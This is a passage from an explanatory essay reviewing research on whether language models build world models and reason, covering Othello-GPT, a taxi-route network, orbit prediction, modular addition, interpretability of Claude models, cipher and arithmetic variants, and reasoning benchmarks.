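Interventions also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, much like the change to the subject of "The keys to the cabinet". The network then averaged 0.10 errors. When they "erased" a disc, it averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the intervention. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

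Othello-GPT was trained only on form, yet it learned to represent the board and use that representation. Bender and colleagues therefore can't rule out a model of the world on the basis of training data alone. But Othello is an unusually easy world to recover because the moves completely determine the board, whereas no collection of documents determines today's weather in Paris.

### Many local rules

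Othello-GPT seems to track the board with many narrow rules, whereas a programmer would write one procedure for turning discs over and use it for every square and direction. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Lin and colleagues, who found a neuron with this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right, because a disc at A4 may well have trapped the discs beside it. It is wrong when D4 is empty, because no disc then traps B4 and C4 from the other side, and other parts of the network have to correct the mistake.

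Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they built a decision tree, a short flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the board, and checked how well it predicted the neuron's activity. In one layer, simple trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. They then picked patterns that make a move legal, such as a particular diagonal, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched the pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell almost to zero in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made it legal, but in only 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore carry out the specific rules their trees describe. But the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

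These rules don't support the surface-pattern claim, because they concern discs on a board rather than which moves tend to follow others in transcripts. But learning hundreds of special cases is a clumsier achievement than grasping Othello's one rule about trapping discs.

The network also uses shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often computes the legal moves before it has finished computing the board state. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal, so the network can predict moves with less information. Even then, altering the board representation changed the predicted moves, so both mechanisms were active. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, suggest that in such cases we should say the network has a world model that explains only part of its behaviour.

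### A map of Manhattan

Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random, ignoring the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns fill up only near the end.

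Vafa and colleagues therefore devised harder tests and tried them on networks trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes, one from slightly varied shortest routes, and one from random routes. All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

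When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the third network's routes, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they forced detours by replacing 1% of the first network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The network trained on wandering was much less affected by detours, but only about half its routes were valid when they replaced three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. They concluded that the networks had not recovered the map.

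But a driver who has a good map and loses their place on it can take an equally strange route. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the network trained on wandering and found that it had a good map but had lost its place on it. For nearly every intersection, they could tell from this activity when the taxi was there. They could also usually recover which intersection each street led to.

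For the intervention, they chose moments when the taxi was one turn from its destination and altered the network's activity to represent a different intersection, also one turn from the destination but in another direction. The network chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. They also found an internal "compass" that represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

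The errors occur because the network represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space with only 1,600 dimensions. The directions overlap, so activating one partly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. On an ordinary ride, the correct intersection has the strongest signal. But training almost never included situations where a ride had already been long and was still far from its destination. In those situations, the correct signal weakens and a wrong one can become stronger. The network can then pick a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the correct one. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections that allow the same turns have similar representations.

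Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of rides with detours that succeeded from 63.1% to 71.9%. Poor localisation therefore caused some of the failures, but it may not be the only cause, since more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed.

Vafa and colleagues were closer to the truth about the two networks trained on shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections. One plausible reason is that efficient routes contain few examples of what happens after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where the network trained on random games coped with forced detours and the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Two networks can therefore predict familiar material almost equally well even when only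 one of them has a usable map.

### Planetary orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also accounts for much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

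Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that accurately predicted the paths of planets in simulated solar systems that weren't in its training data. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. A network that had already learned Newton's law should have needed only a few examples to do this. Instead, the forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on which solar systems they used. They conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb.

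In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. The earlier researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. An untrained network treats neighbouring intervals as no more related than any other two tokens. Even after 20 billion training tokens, the network's token vectors captured positions so roughly that a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. Newton's law depends on the distance between the planet and the sun, which the network couldn't work out reliably from such rough positions.

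Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to its training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. It then learned to fit an ellipse through all the earlier positions, as Kepler did. When they let it use only the most recent positions, it came to represent forces. Recent positions are enough because, over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately:

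next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet moves around the sun in a circle of radius 1, in units where gravity accelerates it towards the sun at a rate of 1. It is now at (1, 0), and one time step earlier, 0.2 units ago, it was at (0.980, −0.199). Its next position is approximately twice its current position, minus its previous position, plus its acceleration times the square of the time step. The acceleration is (−1, 0), so this gives (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0 + 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network with a short memory can't fit a long curve, so learning the force would help it predict the next position.

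A transformer can therefore learn something like Newton's law from prediction, but good predictions don't guarantee that it will. Here, researchers who already knew the law had to choose a design that favoured it. An ellipse correctly describes an orbit, so the network that fitted ellipses also represented its subject matter, but not at the level that would help with new problems about force.

### How a small network learned to add

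Neel Nanda and a different group of colleagues worked out the general method behind one case of grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, with sums that wrap around at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. Beckmann and Queloz explain the method, which is easier to follow on a twelve-hour clock.

Each hour on such a clock is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 12, because 420° and 60° are the same position on the clock.

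A network has no dial to turn, but it can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, and combine two angles using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

For A = 270°, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For B = 150°, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The first formula gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

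The network then scores every possible answer C by computing cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C is correct. The trouble is that near misses also do well. On the twelve-hour clock, 1 and 3 score 0.87 when the correct answer, 2, scores 1. With 113 numbers, the nearest wrong answers score about 0.998. The network solves this by doing the calculation on several clocks at once, with hands that turn at different speeds, and adding up the scores. Here is how this works for 9 + 5 if one hand turns at normal speed and another turns five times as fast:

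| Possible answer | Normal hand | Fast hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 11 or 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With one hand, the correct answer leads by 0.13. With two, it leads by 1. The network that Nanda's group studied combined five speeds.

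Grokking came after about 10,000 passes through the training sums. To study the earlier stages, the researchers took copies of the network from different points in training. In some copies they switched off the parts that carry out the trigonometric method, and in others they switched off everything else. They found that the method had been growing for some time while the network still relied on memorised answers. Scores on new sums jumped only when training removed those answers, so the earlier test scores did not reveal that the network already contained a general method.

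The network cleared away its stored list only when training penalized large weights, which discourages storing a long list. It found the general method only with this penalty, so here too the training conditions determined whether it would find the rule.

### What researchers have found in large models

Nobody has a list of the things a language model might represent, so researchers can't train a probe for each. One solution is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of the model's internal vectors, which encode many things at once, as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature.

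Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to descriptions like "the colored bridge in SF", and to pictures. It responded most strongly only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or landmarks. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The information was therefore present in the model and affected its output. Features like this are found with sparse autoencoders, which can mislead because some of the features they produce are statistical artefacts.

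To see how a model combines information, researchers need to look at more than a single feature. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, traces the steps between input and output in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which together with features for capitals led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a weaker direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", two words that often appear together in texts, so the model was using the two-step route and the word association at the same time.

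The same study examined how the model writes rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, not only when it reached the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". This is strong evidence that a system that produces one token at a time can still plan, by choosing a word in advance and writing towards it.

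These studies trace particular answers rather than explain a whole model. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, and said this gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that the model adds two numbers in a different way from the one it describes when asked.

In 2026, some researchers moved from asking whether a model has a representation to asking when that representation fails to guide the output. The taxi study found that the network had a good map but couldn't always locate itself on it. Beckmann and colleagues also cite Lepori and colleagues (2026), who found that language models can form a representation from their input text and then fail to use it when it is needed. If so, a model may have the information even when its answer is wrong, just as a right answer doesn't prove that the model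 used it.

### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think understanding is grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels by what a model connects. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, as the Golden Gate feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas, and can include tracking how those facts change. Principled understanding replaces separate facts with a rule that generates them.

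The evidence for the conceptual level is good even in large models, because researchers have both found features and changed the output by manipulating them. At the next level, the Dallas study shows a large model combining fixed facts, but the clearest evidence of tracking a changing situation comes from the small, closed worlds of Othello and Manhattan. The best evidence for the principled level is the modular addition network. Large models contain some comparable mechanisms, such as one Beckmann and Queloz mention in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which detects when a line is about to end by comparing the number of characters written so far with the length of a line.

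A pocket calculator also contains a general method for addition, but few people would say it understands anything. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that an engineer built in the calculator's method, whereas the network discovered a rule that unified its training examples. This is a real difference in origin, but it is less clear that it affects what either one understands once it has the method. Someone who thinks understanding requires explaining a rule or applying it elsewhere would not consider a circuit for addition sufficient. Beckmann and Queloz note that such a circuit is fixed once training ends, and that finding a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem is a separate ability.

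The three levels are closest to representational understanding, because none of them requires experience or contact with the world. In that sense, the Othello and taxi networks have some understanding of their small worlds, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has some understanding of where Dallas is.

The claim that surface patterns explain everything a language model does is therefore false. Its defenders can still argue that surface patterns account for much of what large models do, and nobody has traced enough of a large model to say how much. They can also point to the network trained on shortest routes, which predicted turns almost perfectly even though its internal map was very poor. But a model that uses shortcuts may also have general mechanisms, as Othello-GPT, the addition network during training and Claude 3.5 Haiku all did. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas,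 both a general mechanism and word association would produce "Austin". A small town that texts rarely mention together with its state capital would be a better test, because word association would help little.

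## Do models reason, or match problems to familiar ones?

We can't tell from a correct answer like "Austin" how a model reached it, and the same is true of every task people call reasoning. A model that solves a familiar problem may have worked it out, or it may have matched it to similar problems in its training text and adapted their answers. Researchers try to tell which it did by changing the problem so that matching no longer helps.

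### Two definitions of reasoning

Millière and Buckner borrow a demanding definition of reasoning from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, on which someone reasons to a conclusion only if they take their premises to support it. Suppose a detective believes that the thief used a key and that only the butler had one, and concludes that the butler is the thief. If a blow to the head had put the same three beliefs into the detective's mind in the same order, the detective would not have reasoned.

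Evidence for reasoning in this sense would have to show that a system has beliefs and changes them because it sees what supports what. If the detective learns that the gardener had a key too, we expect the detective to withdraw the accusation and be able to say why. A model can do this in a conversation, but a sceptic can reply that this doesn't show the model believed anything. If models have no beliefs, they can't reason in this sense, however well they do on tests.

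Many philosophers and cognitive scientists find this definition too intellectual, because it rules out unconscious reasoning and most of what animals do. It also faces a puzzle that Lewis Carroll posed in 1895. If seeing that the premises support the conclusion is one more belief, the detective needs a further step to get from that belief to the conclusion, and so on without end.

On a more modest definition, reasoning is a procedure that works whatever the content. Millière and Buckner draw here on a distinction by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, whereas the rule for inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" works whatever P and Q are about. If you are told that any wet dax hums and that this dax is wet, you can conclude that it hums without knowing what a dax is. It would be evidence of reasoning in this sense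 if a model did equally well with familiar and unfamiliar content, or if a mechanism inside it processed both in the same way.

Under looser definitions, designed to include animals, judging a new case by its similarity to known ones can be a kind of inference. Someone who accepts such a definition doesn't have to choose between reasoning and matching. Most experiments on language models test whether they meet the modest definition, usually by changing a problem's wording, content or frequency in text while keeping the method for solving it the same.

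### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. To decode it, number the letters from 1 to 26 and compute:

original letter = coded letter − shift (add 26 if the result is below 1)

"Fgnl urer!" is "Stay here!" with each letter moved 13 places forward in the alphabet. Decoding it means subtracting 13 from each letter's position and adding 26 if the result is below 1. F is letter 6, and 6 − 13 + 26 = 19, which is S. With a shift of 12, the same message would be "Efmk tqdq!" Anyone who can decode the first message can decode the second, because the only change is subtracting 12 instead of 13.

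McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, found that GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, much better when the shift was a common one. People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, so web pages contain more than 100 times as many examples of it as of a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13), but less than 3% for every other shift. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had a more general method, though it too did best at 13.

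GPT-4's accuracy depended on how likely the answer was, as well as on the cipher. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages that were likely English sentences, but only 13% of unlikely ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In one message, some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 answered that they "were changed", which differs by one letter both in English and in code.

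McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule. If a model isn't quite certain how to decode the letters, its preference for an answer depends on how well the answer fits the code multiplied by how likely it is as English. Suppose the letters favour "chanted" by 10 to 1, but "changed for security reasons" is 50 times as likely to appear in text as "chanted for security reasons". The model would then favour "changed" by 5 to 1. A person who decoded the message letter by letter would never need to consider how likely the answer is as English.

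Other tasks gave similar results. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. It was better at counting to 30 than to 29, a number people write less often. It could multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but did poorly on an equally simple formula with no special use.

McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones. They deliberately used simple prompts, knowing that asking the model to write out its steps would raise the scores. Their result is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not relying on a procedure that works the same way regardless of content, at least when it answered directly.

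The same researchers then tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Most of the gap between common and rare tasks disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. But accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging on ciphers from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. When the researchers made the tasks harder, some of the gap between common and rare versions returned. The model also used far more reasoning tokens for the rare acronyms than for the common ones, so one version could be harder for it even when the scores were the same.

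### Unusual number bases and irrelevant kiwis

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues made a similar change to arithmetic in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024). People normally write numbers in base ten, where a column carries when it reaches ten. In base nine, it carries at nine, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again.

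Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base ten but much worse in base nine. They also checked that the models understood the unusual condition, for instance by asking which number comes next in that base, so misunderstanding the instructions couldn't explain the whole gap. The models still did better than chance on the altered tasks, which suggests that they had learned something general about addition, mixed with methods that worked only in base ten.

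Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and Martha Lewis altered the alphabet instead. In the original puzzles, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver has to make the same change to "pqrs". Some of the new versions used an invented alphabet with a few letters out of order. If m comes straight after c, for example, "abc" should change to "abm". *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay Mitchell based on a lecture at a 2025 AI conference, reports that people solved these about as well as the originals, while the tested GPT models did substantially worse. The human results rule out the possibility that the altered puzzles were simply harder for everyone.

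In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from a popular school mathematics test into templates, so that they could change the names and numbers without changing the method. Most models' scores fell somewhat, and changing the numbers lowered them more than changing the names. Scores fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant detail. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Some models subtracted them and answered 185.

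The worst-affected model lost about 65% of its score in this way. A model that subtracts the five kiwis has probably matched "but 5 of them" to the many school problems where such a phrase calls for subtraction. But Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the altered problems to people. Some pupils might subtract the kiwis too, because they also learn that every number in a test question is needed for the answer.

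### Tower of Hanoi and the illusion of thinking

All these tests change what a problem looks like. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, another group at Apple, instead varied the length of the problem. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that keep the same rules at every size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

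To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

moves = 2^n − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with fifteen. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles neared that size, the models began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the method in the prompt made little difference. Many readers took these results as proof that reasoning models don't reason.

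The first of Alex Lawsen's two objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* was that the models had to list every move, and a long enough list would exceed their token limit. At seven tokens a move, the solution for fifteen disks would take about 229,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that would print the moves, they wrote one that worked.

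The second objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In one puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own is there. This is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to those versions as failures.

The second objection is correct, so the scores for those puzzles mean nothing. The first explains less than it seems to, because the models already scored close to zero with ten disks, which need about 7,000 tokens, well within the limit. The working program is also weak evidence, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the training text must contain many solutions.

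A better explanation for the failure at ten disks is that even a low error rate per move makes a mistake likely over a long solution. A solver that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 36% chance of completing the 1,023 moves without a mistake. At 99%, the chance is about 1 in 30,000. A person who understood the puzzle would probably also make a mistake when writing out a thousand moves by hand. Failure on large puzzles is therefore much better evidence of how consistently a solver avoids slips than of whether it knows the method.

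Lawsen's objections about length and impossibility do not explain one finding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. Yet it failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11, and usually made its first illegal move after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few worked examples of the river puzzle at that size. If so, familiarity made the difference, as it did with the ciphers.

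### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Teachers often check whether a pupil understands a concept by asking for a definition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who can clearly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme (the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth) can nearly always recognise and write one. If models misunderstand things in other ways, a correct definition from a model is weaker evidence that it understands the concept.

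"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. When they had done so, they still failed about 40% of the time when asked to write an example that met given conditions, or to edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme. When asked about its choice, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

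We would expect a system that relies on familiar text to be better at reciting definitions than at completing a poem, because definitions are among the most repeated texts on any subject, while a particular half-finished poem is new. But people also find it harder to write a rhyme that makes sense than to recite a definition. Mancoridis and colleagues rely on the assumption that people rarely show the same gap.

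People also show signs of pattern matching in some cases. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) describe an earlier experiment by Lupyan in which adults who could correctly state the rule for odd and even numbers still sometimes judged 798 to be odd, perhaps because two of its three digits are. Many of those who answered correctly said 798 was "less even" than 400. Few would conclude that these adults don't know what an even number is.

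### Humanity's First Exam

The experiments so far all used models that are now at least a year old. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy and tested current models on them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Those in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. Some questions are about text, such as reversing a string or following an arbitrary rule. Others are about pictures, such as counting the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them.

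A model's single-try score is the share of questions it answers correctly on one attempt. Its consistency score is much stricter, because to pass a family the model must answer all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16, arithmetic and rule-following | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
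| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna (a small, fast model) | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on consistency. The third column of scores is the closest here to a modern version of the cipher test, since it includes tasks in which a model has to handle symbols strictly by rule and ignore their meaning. The best models are now nearly perfect on these tasks. The models did not decode the same ciphers as GPT-4, so their scores can't be compared directly with its 13%, but the general weakness that McCoy and colleagues found in 2023-era models has largely disappeared from the best ones on tasks of this length.

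Models still show traces of matching problems to familiar ones. About 8% of wrong answers came from solving the well-known version of a question whose details had changed, or from accepting a false premise. These mistakes are the same kind as the kiwi error. Across all 18 models, they account for roughly 440 of almost 59,000 answers, or under 1%, on an exam limited to questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

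Errors in vision account for 73% of wrong answers. The models misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, often partly hidden ones, and 40% of the failures Kelly and colleagues examined were off by one or had a single wrong element. Miscounting overlapping keys is not in itself a failure of reasoning. More time to reason hardly helped with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency on arithmetic and rule-following fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on vision only from 69.9% to 66.8%. The model therefore depended heavily on writing out steps to follow rules, but it could not see by writing out steps.

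The consistency scores are harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have answered only about 70% of the questions correctly on all 16 attempts. It actually did so on 92.4%, because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Other models were less consistent, and across all 18, about half of the lost consistency came from questions a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others.

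When one of the top 12 models failed any of the four questions in a family, it usually failed just one, and models from different companies often failed the same one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but nearly always solved the other three. People easily saw that the four needed the same skill. A model that lacked the skill should fail most of the questions in a family, so these models had it in some sense, and a detail of one version stopped them from using it.

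### People also reason worse with unfamiliar content

Defenders of models often answer these results by pointing out that people make similar mistakes. In a well-known test by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4, or only A. People do much better when a problem with the same logic has familiar content. Suppose you have to check that nobody under 18 in a bar is drinking beer, and you know only that one person is drinking beer, another is drinking cola, a third is 25 and a fourth is 16. Nearly everyone correctly checks the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

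Beliefs about a conclusion can also interfere with judging the argument for it. "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers" seems like a good argument because its conclusion is true, but the same argument with cats in place of roses is plainly bad. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found these content effects in language models as well as people. Models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, and they made mistakes similar to people's when the two conflicted. They were also less confident on the problems that people took longer to answer.

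Studdiford and Lupyan compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday problems that differ by a word or two. One begins "Chicago is north of Ali. Ali turns around", and the question is where Chicago is now. It is still to the north, and a painting north of Ali would be too. But people did better with distant places like cities (64%) than with nearby objects like paintings (58%). They also did well on what happens to soup on the stove after Ali turns the stove on, but often went wrong when the soup was on the table, where it gets colder. People who returned to a question they had got wrong tended to repeat the mistake and even defended their answer, so they weren't just being careless.

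The same kinds of problem were also difficult for a small model, gemma-4-12b. The researchers then looked inside models and found some neurons that responded to a problem's structure and others that responded to its particular content. When they disturbed these neurons, they found that the content neurons were mainly responsible for the models' resemblance to people. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning, in people as well as models, relies heavily on pattern matching.

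If they are right, sensitivity to content alone doesn't show that a system can't reason, unless we also conclude that people don't reason. But the comparison covers only some of the failures, since people coped with Mitchell and Lewis's altered alphabets and GPT models didn't. Nobody has examined the neurons of the 142 people either, so the claim that they use the same mechanism as the models rests on both making similar mistakes, which different mechanisms can also produce.

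Models also seem to resemble people less as they improve. People averaged 71% on Studdiford and Lupyan's problems and gemma-4-12b 61%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and these two were less like people in what they got wrong. On Humanity's First Exam, the order of difficulty for models was nearly the reverse of the order for people. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among people's best subjects and among the models' worst. Defenders of the newest models therefore can't excuse their mistakes as human ones, though on logic problems there are fewer mistakes to excuse.

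### A general mechanism that knowledge can override

Researchers can look for a content-independent procedure directly. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 study in which Y. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short programs such as "a = 7, b = a, c = b" and asked it for the value of a variable. To find the value of c, the network has to trace it back to b, then a, then 7. Early in training it used shallow shortcuts. Later it developed a mechanism that passed information from one link to the next, whichever letters and numbers the program contained. Interventions confirmed that its answers depended on this mechanism. A transformer can therefore learn to reason in the modest sense, at least about small programs it was trained on.

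G. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Millière and Buckner, studied how models trained on ordinary text handle syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Take "All mammals live on land. Whales are mammals. So whales live on land." The conclusion follows from the premises, even though the first premise and the conclusion are both false. They found a circuit, a part of the network that does a particular job, that solves syllogisms on any subject. But other parts of the model store knowledge about the world, and they can override the circuit when the conclusion contradicts that knowledge.

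This explains how a model can have the general procedure and still fail the whale argument. Its knowledge, which usually helps, overrides the procedure. In ordinary life an argument that whales live on land deserves suspicion, so a system built to give likely answers would tend to reject it. Rejecting it is a fault only when someone asks what follows from the premises alone. The same explanation fits "chanted" and "changed", where what is likely in English overrode the actual letters, though nobody has traced a circuit for that case.

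This is only a partial vindication. A procedure that fails when it conflicts with belief is least dependable where people most need it, such as when working out what follows from a surprising result. How often it fails also varies between models, and Millière and Buckner think it is still complicated to say how far such findings apply to the large models people use.

### What a failure can show

In an August 2026 interview introduced by Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argued that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, which Mitchell thinks works through mechanisms unlike ours. Mitchell proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because they also can't rely on what their subjects say. Mitchell sets out six principles for this, the most important of which is to look for other ways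 a subject could have produced the same behaviour and then design experiments to rule them out.

The standard warning is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1904 a commission concluded that its abilities were real. Then the psychologist Oscar Pfungst tested Hans with questions whose answers the questioner didn't know, and Hans could no longer answer correctly. The horse had been watching people's faces to see when to stop, which more correct answers under the old conditions would not have revealed.

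Mitchell's group tested the same suspicion on puzzles in which a solver has to find the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. They asked for the rule as well as the new grid. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for o3 and two other reasoning models. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong or that happened to work for another reason, often one about the numbers that stood for the colours. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid because they had misjudged its size. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability when the puzzles were given as numbers and understated it when they were given as pictures.

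A single failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a model reasons. Any of the models might have failed because of a slip, a hidden key in a picture, a limit on output or a puzzle with no solution. The gap between first-letter and second-letter acronyms also nearly disappeared within about a year, which suggests that a failure doesn't carry over to later models. A failure can still refute a claim about reliability, because one wrong answer shows that a model doesn't always get such questions right.

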